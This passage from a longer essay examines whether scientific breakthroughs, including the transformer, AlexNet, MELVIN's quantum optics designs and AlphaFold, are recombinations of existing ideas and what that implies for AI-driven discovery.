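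In 2016 researchers applied attention within a single sentence to relate its words to one another, a technique now called self-attention. *Long Short-Term Memory-Networks for Machine Reading* (2016) did this inside an LSTM, so the model was still recurrent. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (2016) used no recurrence. It judged whether one sentence follows from another by matching their words through attention and passing the matches through ordinary layers. According to *Neural Network Models for Paraphrase Identification, Semantic Textual Similarity, Natural Language Inference* (2018), the decomposable model achieved the best results on a standard dataset with about a tenth of the parameters of other models. But its basic version ignored word order, so it could not distinguish "the dog bit the man" from "the man bit the dog", and the model output only a label,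 not text.

ByteNet (2016) and ConvS2S (May 2017) had already replaced recurrence in translation with convolutions, the sliding filters used in image recognition. This let them process all positions in parallel. Each filter covers only a few neighbouring words, so connecting distant words takes a stack of layers. The number of operations needed grows linearly with the distance in ConvS2S and logarithmically in ByteNet.

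### What the 2017 paper added

Jakob Uszkoreit, who had co-written the decomposable attention paper, proposed replacing recurrent networks with self-attention. Gundersen writes in *A History of Large Language Models* (2025) that the 2017 group built a network that was in some sense "all attention", though it did not invent attention. Self-attention relates any two words in one operation. For a sentence of 50 tokens with vectors of 512 numbers, a self-attention layer also needs roughly a tenth of the arithmetic of a recurrent one (50² × 512 operations against 50 × 512²).

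Removing recurrence left the network with no information about word order, so the group added to each token's vector a pattern of sines and cosines that encodes its position. Replacing it with attention also blurred detail, because attention averages over many tokens. To fix this, Noam Shazeer proposed multi-head attention, which runs eight smaller attention operations in parallel, each with its own learned queries, keys and values, and joins the results. He also proposed adding the division by √d to dot-product attention, which was already in use without it. Nearly everything else came from earlier work, including the encoder and decoder, the ordinary layers between attention layers, dropout, and the residual connections that add each layer's input to its output.

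The main results were on two standard translation tests. An ensemble averages several models.

| Model | English to German (BLEU) | English to French (BLEU) | Training cost for German (10¹⁸ operations) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ByteNet | 23.75 | not reported | not reported |
| Google's recurrent system | 24.6 | 39.92 | 23 |
| ConvS2S | 25.16 | 40.46 | 9.6 |
| Recurrent mixture of experts | 26.03 | 40.56 | 20 |
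| ConvS2S ensemble | 26.36 | 41.29 | 77 |
| Transformer, base | 27.3 | 38.1 | 3.3 |
| Transformer, big | 28.4 | 41.8 | 23 |

The German result is impressive. The base model trained in 12 hours on eight GPUs and beat every earlier system, including ensembles, with about a third of the training computation of the least demanding competitor. The French result is less clear. The base model scored below all the earlier systems listed, and although the table and abstract give 41.8 for the big model, the text gives 41.0, which would put it behind the best ensembles. An earlier version of the abstract gave 27.5 for German and 41.1 for French, so some of the final margin came from further tuning.

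They also varied the base model one part at a time and measured German translation on a separate set of sentences.

| Change to the base model | BLEU | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 25.8 | |
| One attention head instead of eight | 24.9 | −0.9 |
| 32 heads | 25.4 | −0.4 |
| Keys of 16 numbers instead of 64 | 25.1 | −0.7 |
| Two layers instead of six | 23.7 | −2.1 |
| Vectors of 256 numbers instead of 512 | 24.5 | −1.3 |
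| No dropout | 24.6 | −1.2 |
| No label smoothing, which discourages overconfident guesses | 25.3 | −0.5 |
| Learned position vectors instead of sines and cosines | 25.7 | −0.1 |
| Big model | 26.4 | +0.6 |

"Attention Is All You Need" reports ablations in which multi-head attention, the transformer's most original component, contributed less to translation quality than dropout or depth. None of the ablations removes the division by √d, the position signal or the residual connections, and none restores recurrence. They therefore don't isolate the effect of removing recurrence, the step that made the paper famous, and the case for that step rests on comparisons with other groups' systems.

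### The priority dispute

Schmidhuber has argued for years that the transformer began with his fast weights, and his case has real mathematics behind it. Leave out the softmax, and attention for a query q is the sum of each value vᵢ times the number kᵢ·q. This can be regrouped:

Σ vᵢ(kᵢ·q) = (Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ)q = Wq

Linearised attention uses a matrix W, to which the network adds the product of a value and a key for each token it reads. The fast weights of 1991 changed in the same way. Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber proved the equivalence in *Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (2021) and inferred a limit on how much such a memory can hold.

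The proof does not cover the 2017 transformer. With softmax, each weight depends on all the keys, so the regrouping fails. The 1991 experiments also squashed each fast weight to between 0 and 1, so it was no longer a plain sum. In his *Annotated history of modern AI and deep neural networks* (2022), Schmidhuber claimed only the linearised version, "apart from normalisation", and noted that standard transformers add a projection and softmax. He makes a broader claim in *Munich 1991* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2026), calling his system "the first kind of Transformer". In the same work, David Ha of Sakana AI writes that nearly every core building block of today's language models appeared in Munich within a few months.

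The blogger akmaier, in *Five Months in Munich*, grants the 1991 mathematics but credits the 2017 group with finding the combination of parts, training recipe and hardware-friendly operations that worked on real text. This seems about right. Kazuki Irie, one of the three who proved the equivalence, has since co-written a review with Samuel Gershman, *Fast Weight Programming and Linear Transformers*, that classes fast weight systems as recurrent networks whose state is a matrix. "The first transformer" is then an odd name for them, since the 2017 group's main step was to abandon recurrence. But Schmidhuber's journal version, *Learning To Control Fast-Weight Memories*, offered the method as an alternative to recurrent networks. Both descriptions are defensible, because one can compute the regrouped sum step by step, as he did in 1991, or all at once.

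There is little sign that the 1991 work influenced the 2017 design. Vaswani and colleagues cite the LSTM but nothing on fast weights, and their attention descends from Bahdanau's. Jimmy Ba, Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues had already linked the two ideas, though, describing fast weights in 2016 as a way of implementing attention to the recent past (abstract reproduced on the blog New Savanna, 2024). The dispute matters little for the recombination argument, since attention was at least three years old in 2017 on either account.

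### Recombination, deletion or new idea

The transformer was mostly a recombination of existing ideas, centred on removing recurrence. Its closest relatives had already removed it. The decomposable model relied on attention but could not generate sentences, while the convolutional translators could generate sentences but did not use attention within them. Combining the two gives something close to the transformer, apart from multi-head attention and the scaling factor, which were new but modest.

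Removing recurrence and convolution is better described as a good bet than as a conceptual breakthrough. The best argument that it was a new idea is that it broke a rule. Most researchers assumed that a network for sequences should process them in order, or at least build up from neighbouring words, and dropping such an assumption is transformational in Boden's terms. But other groups had already loosened the rule, nobody had to reinterpret any evidence to drop it, and testing the idea took half a day on one machine. If the transformer counts as a paradigm-level contribution, this weakens premise 2 further.

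The transformer did not look like a new paradigm at first. Recurrent networks were not in crisis in 2017. LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, ran Google Translate, and by Schmidhuber's account they used more than a quarter of the computing power that Google's data centres devoted to running neural networks in 2016. Vaswani and colleagues presented the transformer as a translation model. They tested it on one other task, analysing the grammar of English sentences, where with little tuning it beat most specialised programs. They said they planned to try it on images, audio and video.

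In June 2017, the main evidence for the transformer was a gain of two BLEU points over the best ensemble in English-to-German translation. The larger change came when researchers began to train one big network to predict text and then adapt it to many tasks. Some of the first such systems, ELMo and ULMFiT, used LSTMs. OpenAI's GPT and Google's BERT used transformers in 2018, and by about 2020 transformers were also being used for image recognition and protein structure prediction. A reasonable date for the paradigm is therefore between 2018 and 2020.

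### Whether a search program could have found it

By late 2016 most of the transformer's parts had been published, and so had the idea of automating network design. That year Barret Zoph and Quoc Le at Google published a program that proposed designs, trained them and used the scores to propose better ones. It searched over the settings of convolutional layers and the wiring inside a recurrent unit, so it could not have produced a transformer however long it ran. People would have had to widen the search to include networks without convolution or recurrence.

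A wide enough search would have found a clear improvement. The best single model in late 2016 scored 24.6 on the German test and the best ensemble 26.30, against 27.3 for the base transformer. If the losses in the ablation table carry over to that test, even a two-layer transformer would have scored about 25.2, still above the best single model. But several flaws at once would have hidden the improvement. A transformer with two layers, one head and no dropout would have scored about 4.2 points below the base model, at 23.1. Computing power was probably not the obstacle, since a company with 100 eight-GPU machines could have trained a thousand base models in five days.

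The order of the steps is a bigger problem. A program that started from a recurrent translator and changed one part at a time might well have deleted the recurrence first, left the encoder unable to use word order, and rejected the change. To avoid this, it would have had to add position signals before they were of much use, or make both changes together. A person who understands what recurrence does for a network can see that something must replace it, as the 2017 group did. A program guided only by scores would have to find the two changes by chance.

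Even if a search had found the transformer, it would have measured only how well the design translated text. Someone would still have had to try it on text prediction, images and proteins to learn that it worked for those too, as some of its inventors soon did with images.

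## Recombination, simultaneous discovery and the adjacent possible

AlexNet and the transformer were both mostly new arrangements of existing parts. But they come from one field in one decade, so they aren't enough to show that breakthroughs generally work this way. Sociologists, economists and a few physicists have made the broader case, and the oldest evidence is that several people often make the same discovery independently.

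### Discoveries made more than once

Isaac Newton and Gottfried Leibniz each invented calculus, and Charles Darwin and Alfred Wallace each arrived at natural selection. Sociologists call such a discovery a multiple. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148, including sunspots, which four people reported in 1611. Backpropagation would be on a modern list. Besides Werbos and Rumelhart's group, David Parker and Yann LeCun each worked it out in the mid-1980s.

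If people who don't know of each other's work reach the same idea, the idea can't depend on the peculiarities of one mind. Merton (1963) wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are working on the problem. According to *Classics in Historiography of Science*, his 1961 paper had gone further, proposing that all discoveries are "in principle multiples", including those with a single known discoverer. On this view, other researchers who would have made the discovery stopped when somebody published first. The historian Brooke thought one of the more plausible arguments for this was that scientists worry so much about priority, which suggests they believe rivals are close behind. Henry Cavendish left many discoveries unpublished,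 and other people later made them again.

Merton still thought genius mattered. In his view, an exceptional scientist does the work of many less gifted ones, so without Newton the same discoveries would have taken many people.

Ogburn and Thomas's list is weaker evidence than its length suggests, because many of its entries group discoveries that were not really the same. They credited the principle of hydrostatics to both Archimedes and Simon Stevin, who lived some 1,800 years later and could build on what Archimedes wrote. They counted Kant's and Laplace's accounts of how the solar system formed as one hypothesis, though they noted that Laplace's was more detailed. Yet they left out the circulation of the blood because they thought Andrea Cesalpino's and William Harvey's contributions were too different. Even calculus is a loose match, since Newton reasoned about quantities flowing through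 time and Leibniz about tiny differences.

The conservation of energy has this problem and another one. Bowler and Morus (2020) summarise Kuhn's account, in which a number of scientists reached the idea more or less independently between the mid-1820s and the mid-1850s. Kuhn named 12 pioneers. *Kuhn Revisited*, a 2026 conference paper, expands the group to 20 and concludes that nearly all of them had been in contact with some of the others or knew of their relevant work. It also credits them with grasping only "essential parts" of the concept. The case still supports a more modest claim, that by the 1840s a family of related ideas was within reach of anyone who knew the physics of engines, batteries and heat.

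### How often it happens

A list of simultaneous discoveries can't show how common they are, because nobody compiled a matching list of discoveries made only once. Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews attempts to measure the rate. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academic scientists, 63% said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once in their career. From the share who said it had already happened on their current project, Clancy estimates a rate of about 2.5% per project. In structural biology, researchers deposit their protein models in a confidential archive before publishing, so the archive shows which teams were working on the same protein. Two or more teams had deposited models for 2.9% of proteins. Formal disputes over who invented something first affected only about 0.02% of US patents, although many duplicates presumably never led to a dispute.

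The psychologist Simonton treated chance as the primary cause of discovery, with logic, genius and the spirit of the times helping or constraining a random process of combination. His work on multiples used a simple statistical model. Suppose that many researchers each have a small, independent chance of finding any given idea, and that all ideas are equally easy to find. If an idea has m discoverers on average, the share of ideas with exactly k discoverers follows the Poisson distribution:

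P(k) = e⁻ᵐ mᵏ / k!

With m = 1, the share found by nobody is e⁻¹, or 37%. The share found by exactly one person is also 37%, which leaves 26% for two or more. The table compares these shares with those for a higher and a much lower average.

| Average discoverers per idea (m) | Found by nobody | Found by one | Found by two or more | Multiples among ideas found |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 5% | 15% | 80% | 84% |
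| 1 | 37% | 37% | 26% | 42% |
| 0.05 | 95% | 5% | 0.1% | 2.5% |

When m is 1, most discovered ideas have a single discoverer, even though every researcher in the model is identical. So having only one discoverer doesn't prove that an idea took a rare mind. But the model is also a problem for Merton, because more than a third of the available ideas are never found. The bottom row roughly matches the rate in structural biology. Taken literally, it means that about twenty equally reachable ideas go unfound for each one found. If that is roughly right, a machine limited to ideas already within reach would have plenty left to discover.

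There are two reasons not to take it literally. Publication stops other people from finishing the same work, so the measured rate understates how many people would have made the discovery. Ideas also differ in how easy they are to find. Merton and his colleague Elinor Barber collected 264 multiples, of which 179 had two discoverers and 51 had three. Those two figures imply an m of about 0.85, which predicts about 13 multiples with four or more discoverers, but there were 34. Either some ideas were much easier to find than others, or historians looked harder for co-discoverers of famous discoveries.

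Clancy estimates that if a discoverer drops out and the chance that someone else publishes the idea stays at 2–3% a year, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have published it after 20 years. But Clancy thinks independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big, and those are the ones that matter for new paradigms.

### The adjacent possible

Merton's argument needs some account of why an idea comes within reach when it does. The theoretical biologist Stuart Kauffman called what is within reach the "adjacent possible", a term he discussed in *Investigations* (2000). He started with chemistry, where the adjacent possible of a set of molecules is every molecule that isn't yet in the set but is one reaction away from it. Each new molecule makes further reactions possible, so the boundary keeps moving outwards. The same applies to inventions. Ogburn had already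 remarked in 1922 that nobody could have built a streetcar from what people had in the last ice age, and that the more there is to invent with, the more inventions there will be.

Francesca Tria, Vittorio Loreto and colleagues modelled the idea mathematically in *The Dynamics of Correlated Novelties* (2014). In their model, an urn holds coloured balls, and each colour represents a possible novelty. At each step, someone draws a ball at random and returns it with ρ more of the same colour, so that colour becomes more likely to be drawn again. If the colour has never been drawn before, they also add ν + 1 balls in new colours. This second rule represents the adjacent possible expanding.

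After t draws that have produced D different colours, the urn contains about ρt + (ν + 1)D balls, of which about νD have colours that nobody has yet drawn. The chance that the next draw is a novelty is therefore

νD / (ρt + (ν + 1)D).

If ν is smaller than ρ, the number of novelties eventually grows in proportion to t^(ν/ρ). With ν = 2 and ρ = 4, for instance, doubling the number of novelties takes four times as many draws. Tria and her colleagues found this kind of slowing growth in the words of books, the songs people played on a music website, edits to Wikipedia and the tags people gave to web pages.

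The model fits these records well, but it is weak evidence about science. The data count a song as a novelty if it is new to one listener, which is far from a discovery. The model also has no recombination, since new colours appear after a single draw and never by combining two existing ones. It supports the view that novelties make others possible, but does not show how people get from one to the next.

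Wars provide better evidence that what researchers discover depends on the ideas available to them. After the First World War broke out, journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late, and the share of citations going to papers from the other side fell by 85%. According to a study that Clancy reviews, the titles of papers on the two sides grew less alike every year until the war ended. Soviet and American mathematicians also drifted apart during the Cold War. When contact resumed, a Soviet colleague helped the American mathematician Persi Diaconis with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years and that nobody he had asked in the United States could solve. If ideas became inevitable as soon as their ingredients existed somewhere, the two sides should have kept finding the same things.

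### Counting combinations

In *Recombinant Growth* (1998), the economist Martin Weitzman modeled economic growth as driven by recombination, in which researchers create new ideas by pairing old ones, as plant breeders cross varieties. A stock of A ideas contains A(A − 1)/2 possible pairs. If the stock grows from 100 ideas to 110, the number of pairs grows from 4,950 to 5,995, which gives researchers 1,045 new pairs to try. If 5% of them work, researchers gain 52 ideas, and the resulting stock of 162 creates 7,046 more pairs, which produce another 352 ideas at the same success rate. The stock of ideas soon grows faster than any fixed exponential rate.

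Economies do not grow like that, and Weitzman attributes this to the money and effort needed to turn a promising pair into something usable. In the long run there are far more candidates than anyone can afford to develop, so growth depends on how much of its income a society spends on developing them. This result is theoretical, not empirical, but it suggests that if AI makes ideas easy to generate, progress will be limited by the capacity to test and develop them.

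In *Atypical Combinations and Scientific Impact* (2013), Brian Uzzi, Satyam Mukherjee and colleagues examined which pairs of journals were cited together in 17.9 million research papers. They identified unusual pairs by comparing the real counts with those in reshuffled versions of the citation record. They used a paper's median pair to measure how conventional it was overall, and its most unusual pairs to measure whether it also contained something novel. Papers that combined a very conventional core with a few unusual pairings were the most likely to become highly cited. About 9 in 100 of them were among the most cited 5% in their field, nearly twice the rate for papers in general.

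In *Invention as a Combinatorial Process* (2015), Hyejin Youn, Deborah Strumsky and colleagues studied US patents granted between 1790 and 2010. The patent office labels each invention with codes for the technologies it uses, and the researchers treated each set of codes as a combination. They found that after the nineteenth century, new codes became rarer relative to the number of patents, but new combinations of existing codes kept appearing at a steady rate, in roughly three patents out of five.

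Both studies show that combining is common, and the first shows that a small amount of unusual combining is associated with success. Neither tests whether major advances consist only of such combinations. Citations measure attention, and a highly cited paper can be an incremental advance.

### Making the claim testable

Any discovery counts as a recombination if the parts are small enough. Einstein's 1905 paper, for example, is a recombination of words and symbols. With parts that small, no possible discovery could contradict the claim that every discovery is a recombination, so the claim does not help settle whether new paradigms require more than recombination.

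Comparing a contribution with a list of the ideas its originator had is a fair test only if someone sets the list beforehand. A contribution that needs a term the list can't define is more than a recombination. Uzzi and colleagues used journals as their list, but this makes every paper that cites at least two journals a combination by definition, so their method could never have found an exception. The patent data allow a better test, because a patent can be the first to carry a new code. Most patents aren't, which favours the recombination thesis. However, the patent office creates a code only once enough similar inventions exist to need one, so some real novelties may be filed under old codes.

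A machine that combines items from a fixed list would have trouble inventing concepts that aren't on it. In the 1970s and 1980s, the computer scientist Douglas Lenat wrote the programs AM and EURISKO to generate concepts as well as facts. According to *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, their central challenge was getting a machine to change its own language and invent concepts its designers never specified, and this problem is still unsolved.

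Even a fixed list of techniques and datasets allows far too many combinations to try. AlexNet combined about six established or recent ingredients. Researchers choosing blindly from 1,000 published techniques and datasets would face about 1.4 × 10¹⁵ possible sets of six. A machine checking a million sets a second would need 43 years, and training AlexNet once took at least five days. So knowing that a breakthrough is a combination explains little about how anyone found it. People narrow the choice using analogies, knowledge of why a method works, and hunches about which problems are ready to be solved. Uzzi and colleagues' results suggest that a good choice usually keeps most of the familiar structure and changes a little of it.

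In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one body of research connected fish oil with the thickness of blood and another connected the thickness of blood with Raynaud's syndrome, a disorder of the circulation. No publication had linked fish oil directly to the syndrome, so he proposed the link. A language model trained on both literatures is well placed to make this kind of connection, and there are probably many more such connections than people who have read the right pair of papers.

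### When a machine and a person reach the same idea

If ideas come within reach of everyone who shares the same knowledge, AI systems trained on the scientific literature should sometimes reach them at about the same time as people do. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a possible case. In 2024 The AI Scientist, a program that generates research ideas and writes papers about them, proposed a study of grokking, in which a neural network suddenly starts to answer new examples correctly long after it has memorised its training examples. The program suggested tracking the network's complexity, roughly the length of its shortest description. Months later, human researchers published effectively the same idea, in more depth and with better execution. Jeff Clune, one of the program's creators, speculated that this was convergent evolution, with people and machines drawing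 on the same knowledge and arriving at similar hypotheses.

This is a weak example of simultaneous discovery. The AI Scientist wrote hundreds of papers and its creators noticed the match afterwards, so it matters how many matches one would expect from that many attempts. Researchers were also already exploring the idea. Ziming Liu and two colleagues had published *Grokking as Compression* in 2023, and the title of the program's paper began "Grokking Through Compression". At most, the episode shows that the program could reach an idea that human specialists also thought worth pursuing. A simultaneous discovery can't show that the program could reach ideas people would have missed, because people found the idea too.

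An older program comes closer to that. The physicist Mario Krenn wrote it in 2014 to design experiments with entangled photons, particles of light whose properties are linked. It assembled virtual experiments at random from a toolbox of laboratory equipment, such as lasers, beam splitters and crystals that emit pairs of photons. It added each useful arrangement it found to the toolbox as a new part, which expanded its adjacent possible.

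Krenn allowed the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons in three matching colours, and assumed that the most complex result possible would have 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions, meaning nine joint possibilities for the photons. A week later the program had found a state with ten. It had arranged the light paths so that either crystal could have produced all the photons, with no way of telling which, and this uncertainty supplied the extra possibility. The program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn hadn't known about and that nobody had connected with entanglement of this kind.

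This is recombination in the strictest sense, because the program only joined parts from a fixed list. Yet the result broke a limit that Krenn, an expert, had taken for granted. The search was not restricted by that assumption, so it could include a step that looked impossible to him. The program found the result without any understanding of it, and Krenn and his doctoral adviser, Anton Zeilinger, needed several days of discussion to make sense of it. They and their colleagues then worked out the general principle by hand, and later found that such experiments could be translated into problems about graphs, which are networks of points and lines. That translation has since led physicists to new predictions, some of which other groups have confirmed in the laboratory.

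## Revolutions that began with a tool and revolutions that began with an idea

Krenn's program produced an arrangement of equipment, and the physicists got a new idea by working out why the arrangement worked. The physicist Freeman Dyson thought much of science had advanced in that order, with the tool first and the explanation later. In *Imagined Worlds* (1997) he complained that Kuhn's book had misled a generation into believing that concepts drive all scientific revolutions. Dyson's alternative, which Rickard reproduces in *An excerpt from a Freeman Dyson talk*, is that a concept-driven revolution explains old things in new ways, while a tool-driven revolution discovers new things that people then have to explain.

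Copernicus's revolution began with an idea. Astronomers had recorded the planets' motions for centuries, and he reinterpreted them more than sixty years before anyone pointed a telescope at the sky. Galileo's began with the telescope itself, which he turned on Jupiter in 1610, finding four moons that no theory had predicted.

Dyson counted about twenty tool-driven revolutions in 500 years and seven driven by concepts: quantum mechanics and the six he associated with Copernicus, Newton, Darwin, Maxwell, Freud and Einstein. He never listed the twenty, so that count is only an expert's impression.

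Dyson credited the idea partly to the historian Peter Galison, whose *Image and Logic* (1997) is a history of the detectors used in particle physics. Galison divided physics into theory, experiment and instrument building, as the blog Monoversum (2015) notes. In his account, each has its own traditions, and a break in one need not coincide with a break in the others. Experimenters can keep using a familiar detector while theory changes, or switch detectors while theory stays the same. A machine could therefore start a major change in physics without contributing to theory.

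The germ theory of disease fits neither of Dyson's kinds of revolution neatly. Antonie van Leeuwenhoek saw bacteria in the 1670s with lenses he made himself. This gave scientists something new to explain, but it was not until 1876 that Robert Koch showed that a particular bacterium causes anthrax. Koch had better microscopes, and he also grew the bacterium outside the body and used it to give mice the disease. The idea that tiny living things spread disease was older than the microscope, but there had been no way to test it. *Revolutionary Science* (Casadevall and Fang, 2016) compares several transformative discoveries, including germ theory, and finds no common structure in their causes.

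### Krauss's count of discoveries

Krauss (2024), in *Redefining the scientific method*, tried to replace impressions like Dyson's with data. He collected 761 major discoveries. Of these, 533 had won a Nobel Prize by 2022, and the other 228 came from seven books that list the 100 greatest scientists or discoveries. He coded the methods described in each discovery's main publication.

| Feature | What the publication had to do | Share of the 761 |
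| --- | --- | --- |
| Observation | Describe collecting observational data | 94% |
| Hypothesis testing | Propose an explanation and assess it | 81% |
| Experiment | Carry one out | 75% |
| All three | | 71% |
| Sophisticated method or instrument | Use a tool that extends the senses or the mind | 100% |

Krauss concludes that science depends on its tools more than on the textbook sequence of observation, hypothesis and experiment. But he counts statistics and mathematics as tools. Statistical methods alone appear in 62% of the discoveries, and Roger Penrose's mathematical proof about black holes counts as a discovery made with a method. Any modern discovery would probably meet that standard. The coding also groups mathematics with physical instruments, and the difference matters here because a system that only handles text can use mathematics but can't use a centrifuge.

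The coding records whether a discovery used a tool, not whether a new tool started it. It also lacks a comparison with ordinary papers, most of which presumably use statistics or instruments too. According to the description on the bookshop site Backstory, Krauss's 2026 book *The Engine of Scientific Discovery* makes the stronger claim that a new method or instrument triggered each of these discoveries, usually within a few years. That is much closer to Dyson's thesis, but how convincing it is will depend on how the book defines a tool.

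In *Debunking revolutionary paradigm shifts*, Krauss uses essentially the same collection to argue that progress is cumulative. He finds that scientists have abandoned only 1% of the discoveries and have never completely abandoned a major method or field. The 1% figure is partly a product of the sample, since failed ideas rarely win prizes or appear in "top 100" books. The second finding doesn't count against Kuhn's theory, which doesn't require scientists to abandon a whole method or field. Astronomers, for example, went on doing astronomy after Copernicus. But Krauss is probably right that methods outlast theories, as one would expect from Galison's account.

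### What this means for a machine

Even a weak version of Dyson's thesis matters for AI, because a system that only reads and writes text is badly placed to start a tool-driven revolution. As with Farr's cholera records, it is limited to what people have already measured. It could still contribute to such a revolution, as Francis Crick and James Watson did. They took no X-ray photographs of DNA themselves and built their model largely from other people's measurements, especially Rosalind Franklin's, but someone had to take those measurements first.

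An AI system that designs instruments and runs experiments is better placed to start a tool-driven revolution, and it may not need a conceptual leap to do so. Galileo did not need a new theory to see Jupiter's moons through his telescope. If the sceptic's second premise is that a paradigm-level contribution always takes a conceptual leap, tool-driven revolutions are the most direct evidence against it.

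### MELVIN and its successors

Krenn called his program MELVIN. Its first target was a state of three photons, each with three possible values, in which all three always agree:

(|000⟩ + |111⟩ + |222⟩)/√3

Krenn and his colleagues had spent months at a blackboard without finding a way to produce a three-photon state in which measuring one photon fixes the other two. The problem is hard because there are so many possible designs. *Computer-inspired Quantum Experiments* (Krenn, Erhard and Zeilinger, 2020) gives an example with six light paths. Two types of device join a pair of paths and can each go in 6 × 5 = 30 positions, and ten types act on a single path and can each go in 6 positions, so there are 120 choices for each component. An experiment with 15 components then has 120¹⁵, or about 10³¹, possible designs.

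MELVIN ran quick checks to reject most of its random designs before doing the slow calculation of the full quantum state. It found a solution in about five hours on one core of an ordinary processor. Experimenters built that design more than three years later, and it worked.

Zeilinger thought his students had missed the design because it was asymmetric and the state they wanted was symmetric. Robert Fickler, who worked on the experiment, thought the main benefit was speed. "I felt we could have come up with it as well," he said in Quanta Magazine's *What Happens When AI Starts To Ask the Questions?*, adding that they hadn't.

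The case that this was more than a gain in speed rests on the later ten-dimensional result, which Krenn at first took for a bug. Krenn, Hochrainer and colleagues turned it into a general method in *Entanglement by Path Identity* (2016). In their simplest new example, four crystals can each emit a pair of photons. The first crystal sends its pair to detectors A and C, the second to B and D, the third to A and B, and the fourth to C and D. The first two emit horizontally polarised photons (H) and the others vertically polarised ones (V). The laser is weak enough that more than two pairs almost never appear at once.

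All four detectors can then click together in only two ways. Either the first and second crystals fire, or the third and fourth do, because any other combination leaves at least one detector without a photon. Nothing in the experiment reveals which of the two happened, so the photons are in a superposition of both:

(|HHHH⟩ + |VVVV⟩)/√2

This is an entangled state, although none of the crystals emitted entangled photons. If each detector is a point and each crystal a line between two points, the experiment is a square graph. The graph is useful because each way of making all the detectors click corresponds to a set of lines that touches every point exactly once, and a square has two such sets.

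Physicists had already used the underlying effect in spectroscopy and imaging. But Aephraim Steinberg, a physicist who did not work on the project, told Scientific American that people might never have thought of the generalisation (*AI Designs Quantum Physics Experiments beyond What Any Human Has Conceived*). Another outsider, Eric Cavalcanti, thought such algorithms were still far from having truly new ideas. Both judgements seem reasonable, because MELVIN's output was like an unexplained observation and people supplied the concept.

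Machines have since taken over part of that second step. *Meta-design* (Gragera Garcés, 2026) reports that Krenn's group had a language model write general blueprints for whole families of quantum states, including some previously unknown constructions. The aim was for the system to express what it had learned as reusable rules that researchers can examine, according to the University of Tübingen's *AI develops easily understandable solutions for unusual experiments in quantum physics*.

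Arlt, Gu and Krenn (2025), in *Towards autonomous quantum physics research using LLM agents*, automated an earlier step in the process. Their agent, AI-Mandel, takes ideas from the literature and passes them to a program that designs the experiment. The group found two of the ideas good enough to write separate papers about.

These programs calculate what an experiment would do using known quantum mechanics, so they can find surprising consequences of the theory but never a result that contradicts it. They also arrange known components without inventing new kinds. Better language models won't remove these limits. A tool-driven revolution in Dyson's sense needs real apparatus that can produce results nobody programmed in.

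### AlphaFold

AlphaFold, a program from Google DeepMind, is the best example of an AI system that changed how a field works. It predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from the sequence of its building blocks. Biologists previously determined these shapes with slow laboratory methods such as X-ray crystallography. Philip Romero, a protein engineer at Duke University, told Quanta Magazine that he can now think up a protein and know how it will fold, which gives him a head start on studying what it does.

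AlphaFold has a good claim to be a paradigm-level contribution, though it seems to be a fairly conservative, tool-driven change. Biologists had been asking for decades how proteins fold, and they still judge a predicted shape by comparing it with a measured one. Knowing a protein's shape also doesn't settle what the protein does.

People produced this change by building an AI. They chose the problem, designed the network and trained it on experimental structures that had cost about $20 billion to determine. Pushmeet Kohli of Google DeepMind calls AI "our newest instrument". The comparison with a telescope is imperfect, because AlphaFold learned how to get from sequence to shape without anyone writing down the rules. But it didn't choose the question, and it can't notice that one of its answers is interesting. So AlphaFold shows that an AI can be the tool in a tool-driven revolution, but not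 that an AI can start one. An AI that picked a neglected problem, saw that enough data existed and built the predictor itself would be better evidence of that.

### Self-driving laboratories

A self-driving laboratory connects an AI system to robots, so the system can choose an experiment, carry it out and use the result to choose the next. This means the system is not limited to simulation. *Quo Vadis?* puts such laboratories in their own category because they take part in experiments as well as analysing them.

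As of 2026, AI systems are better at running experiments than at learning something unexpected from them. Zitnik (2026), in *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery*, writes that laboratories have confirmed several findings by AI scientists, but that the full loop from hypothesis to experiment to revised hypothesis is "still often anecdotal". A mathematics program can check each candidate at almost no cost, whereas a biology experiment is slow and expensive and answers only part of the question. Under Zitnik's proposal, scientists still choose which experiments to pursue, while the AI keeps checking the hypotheses against the results.

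In 2023 the builders of the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory reported that it had made 41 of 58 new target compounds in 17 days, with software identifying each product from its X-ray pattern. Chemists at Princeton and University College London re-examined the patterns and concluded that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The robots had done the chemistry, but in many cases the software had apparently misinterpreted the results, mistaking a known compound with its atoms in a disordered arrangement for the ordered target.

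### Seeing what a result means

The A-Lab's trouble supports the obvious objection to the argument from tools, that someone still has to see what an instrument's result means. Scientists have often failed at this too. In 1964 Arno Penzias and Robert Wilson, at Bell Laboratories in New Jersey, picked up a faint hiss in a radio antenna that came from every direction and corresponded to a temperature of about 3.5 degrees above absolute zero. They checked the equipment and cleaned out pigeon droppings but still could not explain it. A group at nearby Princeton recognised it as heat left over from a hot early universe, which the group was already preparing to look for.

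Evidence of the signal had been in the literature for over twenty years. In 1941 the astronomer Andrew McKellar calculated a temperature of about 2.3 kelvin for molecules in interstellar space from the starlight they absorb, but nobody saw what it implied. So a better instrument alone would not have been enough, and a laboratory that only recorded the hiss, or subtracted it as noise, would not have made the discovery.

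But the case is weaker evidence against machines than it looks. In 1948 Ralph Alpher and Robert Herman predicted leftover radiation at about 5 degrees. By 1950 the prediction and a measurement were both in print. Swanson made this kind of connection with fish oil, and a language model could plausibly do the same now. Other signals had no existing theory to connect them to. Astronomers knew from 1859 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory allows, but the theory that explains it did not exist until 1915.

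## What it means for a model to go beyond its training data

A model trained on everything written by 1880 would have had to go beyond its training data to find the theory that explains Mercury's orbit, because no text contained it yet. Sceptics often say neural networks can't do this because they only interpolate, meaning they answer well only between the cases they learned from. If that were right, premise 1, that AI systems only recombine their training data, would follow from how the systems work.

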